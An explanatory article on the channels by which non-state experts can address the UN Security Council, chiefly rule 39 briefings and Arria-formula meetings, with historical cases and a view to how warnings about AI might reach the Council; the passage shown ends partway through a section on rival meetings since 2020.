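# How outside experts brief the UN Security Council: Arria-formula meetings, invited briefers and warnings about AI

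## Who may address the Security Council, and by which channels

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Its fifteen members are states, and diplomats do most of the talking. Scientists, company executives, aid workers and others who represent no government have no right to speak there, but the members can invite them to speak at a formal meeting in the Council chamber or at an informal one, such as an Arria-formula meeting. Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992.

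The Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2023. Since then, members have debated AI repeatedly and have heard warnings from the UN Secretary-General and from prominent people in companies and universities, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* recounts. The reach of such a warning depends a good deal on the channel used to deliver it, and the channels are hard to follow without some knowledge of how the Council works.

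### Members, votes and the presidency

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all member states give the Council the main responsibility for keeping the peace (Article 24) and agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council can therefore bind every member of the UN, as Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, explains in *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019).

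When the Security Council votes, a proposal needs at least nine of the fifteen members' votes to pass. On matters of substance, such as sanctions or the use of force, any permanent member can veto a proposal by voting against it. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, which concern how the Council runs its own work and include the choice of agenda and speakers. A single permanent member therefore cannot keep an expert out of the chamber, but any seven members can by voting no or abstaining, because that leaves at most eight votes in favour.

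Each member presides for one calendar month, in the English alphabetical order of the countries' names, as in the UN Security Council's 1946 draft rules. The president chairs the meetings and plans the month's programme in consultation with the other members. Many presidents also hold a "signature event", a meeting on a theme they choose, and circulate a short concept note beforehand with the subject, the questions and often the speakers. These national choices matter a great deal for technology because the Council has no separate agenda item for AI and no regular cycle of reports on it. The subject has therefore come up mainly when an individual member wanted it to, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Formal meetings on AI have taken place under a broad existing item, "Maintenance of international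 peace and security".

Under rule 2 of the UN Security Council's *Provisional Rules of Procedure*, the president must call a meeting when any Council member asks for one. Rule 3 imposes the same duty when a UN member state refers a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, or when the Secretary-General brings a matter to its attention under Article 99. Before the meeting can go ahead, the members must adopt the agenda, and if one of them objects, that too goes to a procedural vote. The rules are still provisional, though the Council adopted them in 1946; the last revision, in 1982, added Arabic as an official language, as the UN Security Council's *Practices, Procedures and Working Methods* records.

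### What a meeting can produce

A resolution is the strongest text the Council can adopt. It needs nine votes and no veto, and it can place binding obligations on states. A presidential statement is a formal text that the president issues in the Council's name. It carries less legal weight but needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so even an elected member, which cannot veto a resolution, can block it. Press statements, a lesser form in which the president speaks to the media on the members' behalf, also need consensus.

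Members often settle such texts by a "silence procedure". The state in charge of the draft circulates it with a deadline, and the text stands if nobody objects in time. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the members' current agreed guide to working methods, reaffirms that any member may ask for more time or "break silence". For draft resolutions, members aim to allow at least 24 hours so that diplomats can consult their capitals.

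Meetings very often produce no text. Council members held 23 meetings on technology between late 2016 and 2025, including informal ones. Security Council Report found only one text devoted to technology itself, a presidential statement on scientific developments that Switzerland drafted and the Council adopted in October 2024. Based on that record, anyone who briefs the Council on technology should expect no formal decision to follow.

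### Why an outsider needs a sponsor

States have some claim to be heard. Under Article 32 of the Charter, a state that is a party to a dispute before the Council has a right to take part in the discussion. The American Society of International Law calls this provision peremptory in *The Right to Participate in the Debates of the Security Council*. A state whose interests are specially affected can take part under Article 31 and rule 37. Private persons have no comparable claim. The United Nations' official repertoire of Council practice lists rule 39 as the legal basis for hearing them, and under that rule the Council may, but need not, invite them.

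Private individuals, laboratories and companies also cannot put a subject before the Council, however good their evidence. Security Council Report lists those who can: the parties to a dispute, UN member states, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General.

An outside expert therefore needs a sponsor, a state that convenes a meeting or proposes a speaker. For every kind of meeting described below, the sponsor must in practice be one of the Council's fifteen members. The member that holds the presidency is particularly useful because it plans the month's work and proposes the speakers for its own events. The only exception is a letter, which any UN member state can sponsor.

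### Formal meetings and rule 39

Under rule 39 the Council may invite "members of the Secretariat or other persons, whom it considers competent for ...". Their role is "to supply it with information or to give other assistance" while the Council examines matters within its remit. Competence is the only condition, so the same rule covers a senior official from the Secretariat, the UN's own staff, and a professor of computer science. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws (2023), in *Council's fourth ever vote under Rule 39 rejects a briefer on Ukraine*, point out that it makes no legal difference whether the speaker represents an institution or comes in a personal capacity, although Council members sometimes argue about this.

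Two of the Council's public meeting formats matter most to an outside speaker. In a "briefing", the invited speakers go first and Council members may then make statements. In an "open debate", states that are not on the Council may also ask to speak, and briefers are optional. The Council can also invite outsiders under the same rule to a "private meeting", a formal session without public or press. In their 2024 note, Council members ask briefers to limit their opening remarks to 15 minutes and other speakers to keep to five. They accept briefings by video link where appropriate, so an expert need not be in New York. The UN broadcasts public meetings and keeps a verbatim record of them.

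Most invitations pass without comment. When a member objects and asks for a vote, the outcome can depend on whether the Council votes on the invitation or on the objection. In October 2020 Russia held the presidency and proposed José Bustani, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as a speaker on chemical weapons in Syria. The United Kingdom and five other members objected. China wanted the Council to vote on the objection, which would have required the objectors to find nine votes. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, explain why only a vote on the invitation was correct. Inviting someone under rule 39 is a decision of the Council, and Article 27 of the Charter requires nine affirmative votes for a procedural decision, so the sponsor must find the nine votes. Bustani got three votes, with six against and six abstentions,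 and did not speak. If the Council had voted on the objection, the six opponents would have been three votes short of keeping him out.

By March 2023 the Council had voted down only four speakers under rule 39 in its history. Three of those cases concerned political recognition: a Namibian party in 1981, and people connected with separatist authorities in eastern Ukraine in 2018 and 2023. Bustani's case is the closest to that of a technical expert, because his opponents attacked his competence. They argued that he had left the organisation many years before it dealt with Syria's chemical weapons, and so had no relevant knowledge to offer. China replied that he had rich experience of how the organisation worked. An AI researcher who briefed on another company's system could meet the same objection, and the members would decide the matter by vote because no rule or independent panel would settle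 it.

After the vote went against Bustani, the Russian ambassador read Bustani's text to the Council as part of Russia's national statement, over French protests. A state that has the floor can say what it likes, including another person's words, but those words are then presented as that state's position.

### Rule 39 and Article 39

Rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, which governs whom it may hear, can be confused with Article 39 of the UN Charter, but the shared number is a coincidence. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can then impose binding measures, including sanctions, the interruption of communications and other steps short of force under Article 41, and military action under Article 42. Inviting a speaker is a procedural decision that no state can veto, whereas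 a resolution containing an Article 39 finding is substantive and can be vetoed by any permanent member.

A threat to the peace need not involve weapons. In resolution 2177 (2014) the Council found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In resolution 2532 (2020) it used weaker language for the COVID-19 pandemic, describing it as likely to endanger peace. Security Council Report regards such findings as more political than legal, which leaves members wide discretion. It also considers the Charter technology-neutral, because the Charter's rules depend on effects. On that reading, the effects of an AI system could qualify as a threat to the peace if they were grave enough, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation considers thinking on how AI bears on Article 39 still underdeveloped.

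An expert who speaks under rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure can describe a danger and urge the members to act on it, but only the Council can determine, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that the danger is a threat to the peace. States are wary of asking for that determination, and few have invoked Article 39 when writing to the Council about cyberattacks. Article 34 is a milder alternative, under which the Council may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. Security Council Report thinks many serious cyber incidents would fit that description.

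### Arria-formula meetings, open and closed

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering that one or more Security Council members convene to hear from people they choose on a matter within the Council's remit. It does not count as a Council meeting, even when all fifteen members attend. Members do not adopt an agenda or vote on the speakers, and those who did not convene the meeting can stay away, and sometimes do. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) attributes the format's appeal to this freedom: members have used it when they could not agree to take up a subject formally, as with the security effects of climate change in February 2013, when the Secretary-General was among the speakers.

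A procedural vote can block a formal Council briefing, but it cannot stop members from meeting informally under the Arria formula. In March 2018 France proposed that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights brief the Council on Syria. Russia objected to the agenda, and the proposal won eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. Members then immediately organised an Arria-formula meeting to discuss human rights in Syria.

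The convener decides whether an Arria-formula meeting is open or closed. Other states attend open meetings, often along with non-governmental organisations, and the UN frequently broadcasts them. The first broadcast was in August 2016, of a meeting on the siege of Aleppo in Syria, and in 2019 the UN broadcast 17 of 22 meetings. In closed meetings, Council members talk with the speakers in confidence. Closed meetings were the norm for about twenty years but have become unusual. *After several years of drift, is it time to rethink the "Arria-formula" meeting template?* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) counts five between 2012 and 2019, all with heads of the human rights sections of UN peacekeeping operations.

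Neither version usually leaves an official record or an outcome. A convener can partly make up for this by asking the UN to circulate the speeches as a document. The United States did this in June 2023 for the presentations and statements from an Arria-formula meeting on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

### Informal interactive dialogues

An informal interactive dialogue resembles a closed Arria-formula meeting chaired by the Council president. A UN Security Council (2024) concept note, written for a dialogue with Arab states under Slovenia's presidency, follows the Council's 2012 handbook in defining the format as an informal private meeting at which members hold an "off-the-record discussion" with one or more states from outside the Council. The definition mentions only states, and visiting governments and UN officials are the natural guests. The Council's own guidance, in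 the UN Security Council's 2024 note, is looser. It lists these dialogues among the ways the Council may, when it deems appropriate, seek the views of "non-Council members and bodies".

Under that wording, a reluctant member can block a dialogue more easily than an Arria-formula meeting, which needs only its convener. If the president is unwilling to chair a dialogue, the other members have no easy way around this until the presidency rotates at the end of the month.

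Peru used the format during its presidency in July 2019 to discuss drones. The Council had publicly debated unarmed drones as a peacekeeping tool in 2014, when some states valued the better view of the ground and others worried about sovereignty and who would control the data. Armed drones were a more sensitive subject, which members had left mainly to subsidiary bodies such as the Counter-Terrorism Committee. Peru's dialogue brought both armed and unarmed uses before the full Council. The meeting was not public, but Security Council Report sees it as a sign of growing willingness to confront the effects of new technology directly.

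On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical applications of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, a cautious choice of topic. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulating it, and thinks the use of AI in the Council's own peace work could be a less contested place to start. Peru's dialogue had included the dangers of armed drones, while the one on AI concentrated on how the technology could help peacemaking. Because both dealt with a technology in general, they are precedents for discussing a technical subject privately, but much weaker evidence of how members would handle an urgent warning in the same format.

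### Any other business, and letters

An expert's information can also reach the Council through two channels without the expert being present. The first is "any other business", a standing item in the Council's closed consultations, which the UN Security Council's 2024 note lists as "Other matters". Any member or the Secretariat can use it to raise an issue that is not on the agenda. Members ask each other to give a day's notice where possible and to say briefly what they hope to achieve. Outside experts do not attend, so an engineer with a warning would have to persuade a diplomat or a senior UN official to deliver it, and could not answer the questions that followed.

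The consultations are confidential, but members can agree on points for the president to give the press afterward. They can also speak to reporters on their own behalf, as three members did after a March 2020 discussion of a cyberattack on Georgia.

The second channel is a letter. Any UN member state can write to the Council's president and have the letter circulated as a UN document. Governments use such letters to make accusations about technology. Albania wrote in September 2022 about a cyberattack that it blamed on Iran, and Moldova wrote in September 2025 about what it called Russian hybrid warfare during its elections. A state can also attach other material, such as an expert's report, which then reaches every delegation. The Council does not have to discuss a letter unless the state also asks for a meeting and a Council member takes up the request.

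### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who can start it | Who can block it | Can an outsider speak? | Record or webcast | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal public meeting (briefing or open debate) with speakers under rule 39 | Any Council member can request it; the presidency schedules it | Any seven members who withhold their votes on the agenda or the speaker; no veto | Yes, by invitation | Verbatim record and webcast | Resolution, presidential statement, press statement or nothing |
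| Open Arria-formula meeting | One or more Council members | Nobody by vote; members can stay away | Yes | Usually no official record; often a webcast | No Council decision; the convener can have speeches circulated |
| Closed Arria-formula meeting | One or more Council members | Nobody by vote; members can stay away | Yes, in confidence | Neither | No Council decision |
| Informal interactive dialogue | The presidency | A president who declines to chair it; reluctant members can press against it | Yes, by invitation, though guests are mostly officials | Neither | No Council decision |
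| Any other business | Any Council member, or the Secretariat | No vote needed | No; a member or UN official speaks for the expert | Neither | Agreed points for the press, or a later meeting |
| Letter to the president | Any UN member state | No vote needed | No; a state can attach the expert's text | The letter is itself a UN document | A meeting, if a Council member pursues it |

The main attraction of a formal briefing is authority, because the expert addresses the Council itself, the words enter its permanent record, and the members listening can adopt a text. An open Arria-formula meeting can be just as public and may hear a wider range of speakers, since the convener can invite people whom a formal meeting would reject. But people who work in conflict zones may put themselves, their organisations and their families at risk when they speak on camera in New York. Sievers and Daws infer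 that these speakers hold back, so that open meetings spread the message further but Council members probably learn less from them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company employee who could describe a dangerous fault in an unreleased system only in confidence.

For that person, a closed Arria-formula meeting or an informal interactive dialogue would be the better choice. Security Council Report (2024) named both as ways for the Council to get accurate and timely information, and said that the Council had already used them to good effect. They also suit members who want to ask basic questions about a technical subject without revealing their ignorance in public. But the expert loses some leverage, because there is no public record to hold against members who do nothing. According to the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, the Council's ten elected members have asked for a healthy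 balance between public and private meetings for similar reasons, since they want both visibility and candid exchange.

Informal channels are not always faster, even though an Arria-formula meeting or a point under any other business needs no vote. Some of the quickest responses to technology-related incidents have been formal. When communication devices exploded across Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024, Lebanon wrote to the Council on the 19th, Algeria pressed Lebanon's case as a Council member, and the Council met in public on the 20th. After Poland reported Russian drones in its airspace on the night of 9 September 2025, the Council held an emergency briefing on the 12th. By contrast, members took eight days to discuss the drone attack of 29 July 2021 on the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman, and did so in closed consultations under any other business.

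Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in both of the fast ones a government could point to a physical event on or above its own territory, and it asked for a meeting at once. An outside expert has no such event to point to and cannot call for a meeting, so the expert must first find a state willing to act. Often the easiest request is for an Arria-formula meeting, which a Council member can hold without any other member's consent. Nearly two-thirds of the 23 technology meetings up to 2025 took that form, which Security Council Report attributes in part to the political sensitivity of the subject.

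## How to convene an Arria-formula meeting

In March 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking apart, Jozo Zovko, a priest from Bosnia and Herzegovina, came to New York to tell members of the Security Council about the violence at home. *The Arria Formula* (Paul, 2003), a short history for the monitoring group Global Policy Forum, recounts that Zovko asked to meet members individually and that only Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador, agreed. Arria held the Council presidency that month and wanted the other members to hear Zovko too. Under the practice of the time, only government delegations and UN officials could speak at Council meetings, so Arria invited the members to have coffee with Zovko in the delegates' lounge, and many came.

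In *How Arria-Formula Meetings Got Their Name*, an interview with PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, Arria recalled that the Secretariat had told members nothing about the killings that Zovko described. Arria soon arranged a similar meeting with Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who was investigating political violence in the last years of apartheid. Members held seven of these meetings in 1993. The meetings also moved from the lounge to a basement conference room, where the Secretariat provided interpretation.

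The early guests were mostly presidents, ministers and senior officials, and members disagreed for several years about whether anyone else could come. Elected members argued that officials could already address formal meetings, so the new format should serve people who could not. Britain and Russia were among the members that wanted to reserve it for officials. In 1996 Chile's ambassador, Juan Somavía, met resistance to an Arria-formula meeting with humanitarian organisations and negotiated a separate format, which members used only once. In September 1997 some delegations refused to count Portugal's meeting with Pierre Sané, the head of Amnesty International, as an Arria-formula meeting, so Portugal had to call it an "ad hoc" event.

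Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) returned to Arria-formula meetings in April 2000, after Britain got a new government and a new ambassador who were more favourable to them, according to Paul. No written rule had excluded NGOs, so members could readmit them without a new one once their attitude changed.

### How often members use the format

Security Council Report keeps a list of Arria-formula meetings together with Sievers and Daws, and with help from the UN Secretariat. That list and the organisation's other counts give these totals for 1992 to 2020:

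| Period | Meetings in each year, in order |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 2, 7, 8, 7 |
| 1996–1999 | 20, 13, 12, 9 |
| 2000–2004 | 7, 13, 14, 4, 8 |
| 2005–2009 | 7, 9, 6, 5, 5 |
| 2010–2014 | 2, 1, 10, 6, 6 |
| 2015–2020 | 17, 12, 17, 21, 22, 22 |

Members held another 11 meetings in the first four months of 2021. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* column for May 2021 linked the rise since 2015 to the start of broadcasting in 2016 and to bitter disputes over subjects such as Crimea and Syria. Recent totals are lower, with 15 meetings in 2024 and 12 in 2025, the latest full year. Slovenia, which sat on the Council in both years, reported taking part in 27 Arria-formula meetings, equal to the combined total.

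The older figures are approximate because nobody kept a complete record of informal meetings. Paul mentions reports that the Secretariat's own list disappeared from the UN computer system during the disputes of 1997. The yearly figures up to April 2021 add up to 303, while Security Council Report's total for the same period was 320. The UN Secretariat's *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2015* called that year's 17 meetings the most ever, although members had held 20 in 1996.

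Civil society speakers were rare at Arria-formula meetings in the 1990s but became the norm in the early 2000s. According to UN Secretariat sources cited by Security Council Report, they took part in only three meetings between 1993 and 2000. They spoke at 6 of the 13 meetings in 2001, 9 of 14 in 2002, and all 19 held from 2003 to 2005. In 2019 they spoke at 17 of 22.

The share appears to have fallen since. The list names the speakers at nearly all of the 26 meetings between January 2024 and early August 2025. About half of those meetings had at least one speaker from outside governments and international organisations, even counting academics, journalists and company staff as well as NGOs. The named speakers at the others were mainly UN officials, diplomats and representatives of bodies such as the Red Cross. An independent expert therefore competes for a place with officials who could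 often brief the Council formally.

### The texts that govern it

Council members work from three texts, none of which is strict. The oldest is an informal paper the Secretariat prepared in October 2002. It describes Arria-formula meetings as "very informal, confidential gatherings" at which members can have a "frank and private exchange of views" with people the convening member thinks it useful to hear. The paper also states that the meetings "do not constitute an activity of the Council".

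In December 2006, Council members agreed by consensus on a "common understanding" about the format. According to Sievers and Daws, it encourages members to use the Secretariat's paper as a guideline "without undermining the flexibility" of the meetings. A convener can therefore open a meeting and allow cameras without breaking a rule, although this departs from the original description of the format.

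The third text is the presidential note on working methods, known as "note 507" after its document number. On 13 December 2024, the Council replaced the 2017 version, which covered Arria-formula meetings in paragraphs 98 and 99, with S/2024/507. The new version was still current in August 2026, when members debated its implementation under an agenda item listed in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*.

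In paragraph 109 of the current note, members of the UN Security Council say they intend to use Arria-formula meetings "as a flexible and informal forum for enhancing their deliberations". They may invite "any Member State, relevant organization or individual". They also agree to consider using the meetings to improve contact with civil society, and encourage each other to lengthen lead times and define the topics that participants might address. The 2006 version also encouraged participation by video link, which the current paragraph leaves out. Paragraph 110 lists the meetings among the ways to seek outsiders' views.

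The paragraph on the format sets no notice period, minimum number of sponsors or procedure for approving speakers, so most of what follows depends on custom and the convener's judgement.

### Finding a sponsor and co-hosts

An outsider begins by persuading a Council member to sponsor the meeting. The sponsor does not have to be powerful or hold the Council presidency. Arria told PassBlue that Venezuela could call a meeting with the same influence as Russia or the United States, and elected members have convened most Arria-formula meetings. Between January 2024 and early August 2025, 13 members, including all five permanent members, organised at least one.

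The meetings a Council member has already convened are a reasonable guide to whether an expert should approach it. South Korea convened a meeting on cyber threats in April 2024, and the United States convened one on commercial spyware in January 2025. Elected members leave after two years, so a state that convened a relevant meeting may no longer be on the Council.

The sponsor then decides whether to recruit co-hosts. Since 2017, these have sometimes included states outside the Council, which cannot convene an Arria-formula meeting alone. Incoming members can co-host to announce a priority before their term begins, as Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Germany and Indonesia did with a meeting on water in October 2018. Former members can co-host to keep working on a subject. A directly affected country can add authority to a meeting, as the Central African Republic did in February 2019 when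 it co-hosted one on children in its own conflict.

Security Council Report noted that Panama planned a meeting for February 2026 on the recruitment of children as soldiers, with Greece, Liberia and several states outside the Council as partners. A broad group makes it harder for critics to present a meeting as one government's campaign, but its members need time to agree on speakers and wording.

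Sievers and Daws also object that meetings with many hosts and open attendance have become much like the "side events" that any UN member state can arrange. Arria had a similar worry in the 1990s. When the president of the General Assembly wanted to let all UN members convene Arria-formula meetings, Arria replied that the format had to stay manageable. An expert who needs a quick hearing can do without co-hosts. Of the 26 meetings mentioned above, 23 are listed with a single organiser.

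### Choosing the subject and speakers

The subject must fall within the Council's responsibilities, but it need not be on the Council's agenda. Angola and Spain convened a meeting in March 2016 on food security, which was not on the agenda at the time. Members have introduced technological subjects in the same way. Spain and Senegal organised the first meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016, and Russia planned one for 29 December 2025 on the uncontrolled use of satellites in low Earth orbit. Greece, France and South Korea convened a meeting devoted to AI in April 2025.

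Before convening an Arria-formula meeting, a sponsor should ask whether a formal briefing is possible instead. Security Council Report observed that many of the Arria-formula meetings elected members organised in 2019 and 2020 were on widely supported subjects, and that the same people could arguably have briefed the Council formally. It found that many members valued the format most when it filled a gap that neither a formal meeting nor an informal interactive dialogue could fill.

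The sponsor chooses the speakers, and recent sponsors have often picked about three. For the spyware meeting in January 2025, the United States invited a researcher from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, a director of the Google team that tracks government-backed hackers, and a journalist from El Salvador. They brought independent research, a company's knowledge of attacks, and the view of a profession that spyware threatens. For its cyber meeting in April 2024, South Korea invited an executive from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, and two UN disarmament specialists. For a warning about a technical system, a similar mix would let members hear evidence from someone who knows the system and check it with a specialist who does not work for its maker.

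A poorly attended meeting reflects badly on its sponsor, and Arria warned members against calling one that draws only two countries. It is therefore prudent to ask other delegations beforehand what they think of the subject and speakers, although the sponsor does not need their consent.

### Writing the concept note and booking a room

Once the subject is settled, the convener writes a concept note and sends it to the delegations it wants to attend. Security Council Report's *UN Documents Most Recent* records, for example, that Somalia prepared one for a meeting on peacebuilding that it organised on 12 January 2026. For an expert, the note's questions to members deserve the most care, because diplomats often write their statements before the meeting. A request to discuss "emerging risks" is more likely to draw general remarks than a question about which office should receive reports of a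 dangerous incident.

The convener can also write to the Council president and ask for the note to become an official document, which gives it a document number before the meeting. Conveners frequently do this, according to a 2019 column in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* series.

The choice of room affects the conversation. In Paul's time, members usually met in a comfortable conference room with full interpretation, and the inviting member took the chair. The Council avoided scheduling anything else at the same time, and ambassadors or their deputies usually came. More recent conveners have used large rooms such as the Trusteeship Council chamber. Sievers and Daws think these rooms and their crowds have made exchanges less spontaneous, since most people read prepared statements. A small room suits a technical briefing better if the speakers expect detailed questions.

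Members can also meet elsewhere. They heard from civil society in Kabul in November 2003, during a Council visit, and in Nairobi a year later. From March 2020 the pandemic moved the meetings online, which made it easier for senior officials and a wider range of speakers to take part and meant that distant experts did not have to travel.

The Council's official monthly programme does not include Arria-formula meetings, and the UN's daily *Journal* does not normally announce them. Under the 2024 note, the president may choose to list activities outside the programme in an unofficial addendum. The convener should therefore invite the intended audience directly.

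### Open or closed, with or without cameras

Conveners can choose how open to make the meeting. Until 2000 only Council members attended. That year the Council began letting other UN member states sit in if they wrote to the president for permission and did not speak. Portugal and the United Kingdom held the first meeting officially open to all diplomatic missions on 8 March 2012, on women's role in mediation, although a few earlier conveners had held open meetings. One was the United States, which convened a meeting on Darfur in September 2006 with the writer Elie Wiesel and the actor George Clooney.

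Since the Aleppo meeting of 8 August 2016, people worldwide have been able to watch some Arria-formula meetings by webcast. In 2018, the UN webcast and archived 16 of the 21 meetings. A convener can still open a meeting to other delegations without webcasting it, as was normal between 2012 and 2016. Other Council members have blocked some webcasts, so a convener cannot count on having one.

A public meeting is useful when the aim is to put pressure on governments. Arria argued that open meetings prevent permanent members from later claiming they did not know about an event. A public meeting can also draw attention to a problem the Council has not yet taken up, as the early meetings on cyber threats did. An expert whose evidence is already public gains little from meeting in private.

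There is also a strong and increasingly supported case for closed meetings. Thompson (2025), in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report*, told the Council during an open debate in November 2025 that public meetings are good for stating positions but do not allow the interaction that leads to solutions. Thompson recommended closed Arria-formula meetings for civil society speakers, who might be more comfortable giving a frank analysis in private. Thompson also repeated a long-standing criticism that the Council's closed consultations are a poor substitute because members largely read out their public views there too.

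Safety is a second reason. In 2019 Libya's representative wrote to the Council president to criticise an NGO speaker's briefing at a formal meeting. Seven Council members replied in writing that they trusted the speaker would be able to continue working unhindered. In the 2024 revision of note 507, members encouraged each other to reduce the risk of reprisals against people who brief the Council, and the UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Adoption of Revised Presidential Note 507* (2024) highlights this change. The new text concerns speakers under rule 39, so a convener of an informal meeting would have to arrange comparable protection. One way is to hold the meeting in private, although a speaker should still ask who will be in the room.

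Closed meetings may also help members to agree. Venezuela wrote in 1999 that the original format was useful for "reconciling approaches among its members". Sievers and Daws find that open meetings have more often divided members, and think governments find it harder to shift position in public. They recommend choosing case by case, based on the sensitivity of the subject, the vulnerability of the speaker and how much more members could expect to learn in private.

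### Holding the meeting and leaving a record

The convening member opens the meeting, introduces the speakers and gives the floor to the delegations. Speakers can expect only a few minutes. At a 2021 meeting about social media, one NGO director had seven minutes to speak and chose to present six of 26 recommendations. The convener can leave time for questions and ask delegations to keep their statements short, but cannot make them ask questions or be brief.

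An Arria-formula meeting normally has no official record, so a convener who wants one has to create it afterwards. The usual method is to write to the Council president, attach a summary and ask for it to be circulated as a Council document. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Summaries of “Arria-formula” meetings published as Security Council documents*, found that nobody did this during the format's first 15 years. The United Kingdom was first, after a meeting on reform of security forces in February 2007. By mid-2016, conveners had published only five summaries this way.

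Some Council members object to publishing summaries of Arria-formula meetings, arguing that the meetings are not official Council activities. They cannot easily prevent it, because the convener publishes the summary under its own name. A summary in the president's name would need the consent of all fifteen members.

Conveners usually state that the summary is theirs alone. When Australia, France and the United States summarised a meeting on human rights in North Korea in 2014, they specified that the text did not imply that any state endorsed the comments in it. Conveners who want the Council to act can also use the summary or its covering letter to propose the next step. In their covering letter, the three states urged the Council to discuss the subject formally. Angola and Lithuania ended their 2015 summary, on illegal arms and poaching in Africa, by requesting a formal meeting and a concrete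 outcome.

Summaries can take weeks or months to appear. Angola and Lithuania sent theirs about two weeks after the meeting, while the one on North Korea took three months. Russia's summary of a 4 June 2025 meeting on Ukraine became a Council document dated 14 July, according to the UN Digital Library. For an urgent warning, it would be better to have the speakers' texts ready and attach them to a letter the same day. This would also preserve the experts' own words, which a convener's summary may soften or leave out.

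### A closed meeting with social media companies

On 28 October 2021 Kenya, which held the Security Council presidency, convened a closed online Arria-formula meeting about hate speech and incitement to violence on social media. It organised the meeting with the UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect. The Kenyan government had seen social media mobilise people during elections and thought the platforms could destabilise societies in transition, according to the Kenya Embassy in Algiers' *Kenya assumes the presidency of the UN Security Council*.

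Most of the details here come from a preview, Security Council Report's *Arria-Formula Meeting on Hate Speech and Social Media* (2021). The organisers arranged for policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and TikTok to take part, along with the UN's adviser on the prevention of genocide and Brett Solomon, the director of the digital rights organisation Access Now. They limited attendance to current and incoming Council members. In the concept note, they said they wanted governments, the UN and the companies to discuss incitement in conflicts, and suggested that social media could also give early warning of violence.

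The companies had good reason to prefer a private meeting. Frances Haugen, a former data scientist at Facebook, had recently filed whistleblower complaints with internal documents, according to which the company's automated systems removed less than 5 percent of the hate speech on the platform. Press reports added that Facebook had known its weak moderation in languages other than English left it open to abuse in several volatile regions, some of which were on the Council's agenda. On camera, an executive would probably have repeated statements the company's lawyers had approved. In private, a diplomat could ask how many moderators spoke the language of a particular country at war, and the executive could admit to a gap without making the next day's news or showing those who spread incitement where moderation was weak.

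It is not known whether the executives were more open. The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2021) gives only the meeting's title, date and online format. Some participants published their own contributions, however. Access Now (2021) posted the speech in which Solomon told Facebook to change its practices as well as its name and called its investment in the problem "insulting". In India's statement, *Arria Meeting on “Addressing and Countering Hate Speech”*, Mathur (2021) thanked Kenya and the speakers for their insights. Neither text includes the companies' replies.

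A closed meeting is therefore only partly private. Participants published their own remarks without releasing a transcript of the whole discussion. A company that plans to disclose a fault in an AI system should agree with the convener beforehand on what participants may repeat, since a critic's published speech could reveal the subject of the disclosure. Solomon offered to help convene a later Arria-formula meeting, "perhaps even on the public record".

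### The same-day meeting on Syria

The fastest example of convening an Arria-formula meeting is the one on human rights in Syria on 19 March 2018. Members organised it "on the spot", according to Security Council Report, after France's proposal for a formal briefing had failed.

Arria seems to have been describing the same day when he told PassBlue about a human rights report that members blocked at ten in the morning and heard at three in the afternoon. He said that France, Britain and the United States called the second meeting, and that it got more press coverage than a regular one would have. He dated the event about a year too late and blamed a Russian and Chinese veto, although the decision was procedural and no veto applied. The times may also be inexact, but both accounts describe a change of format within a day.

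The conveners could move so quickly because the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was already due to brief the Council, the sponsors had agreed on the subject, and the other delegations had come prepared to discuss it. The conveners only had to find a room and invite the members. An expert without a sponsor would have to go through the earlier steps first, and no rule would shorten them. But a sponsor that expects to lose a vote on a formal briefing can prepare in the same way and have an Arria-formula meeting ready for that afternoon.

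## How Arria-formula meetings lose credibility

In March 2018 France and its partners used an Arria-formula meeting to discuss Syria over Russia's objection. Russia and China can convene these meetings too, and a host does not have to invite anyone who might contradict its chosen speakers. A government that disputes the UN's account of a war can therefore present its own account on UN premises, and its opponents can respond by holding their own meeting.

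### Rival meetings since 2020

Council members were already using the format against one another before Russia took it up. Security Council Report's *Is There a Single Right Formula for the Arria Format?* classes at least 6 of the 22 meetings in 2019 as potentially divisive, on subjects such as Syria, Myanmar and climate change. Russia apparently convened none of the six. It had organised only four Arria-formula meetings before 2020, the last in 1998, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Syria Chemical Weapons* (2020). Two were on Angola, one on Sierra Leone and one on sanctions against Iraq. China had organised none before 2020.

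Potentially controversial meetings rose to at least 10 of 22 in 2020. Russia organised nine meetings between January 2020 and April 2021, including three on chemical weapons in Syria and two on Crimea, the Ukrainian territory it annexed in 2014. China co-organised one of the Syria meetings, in September 2020.

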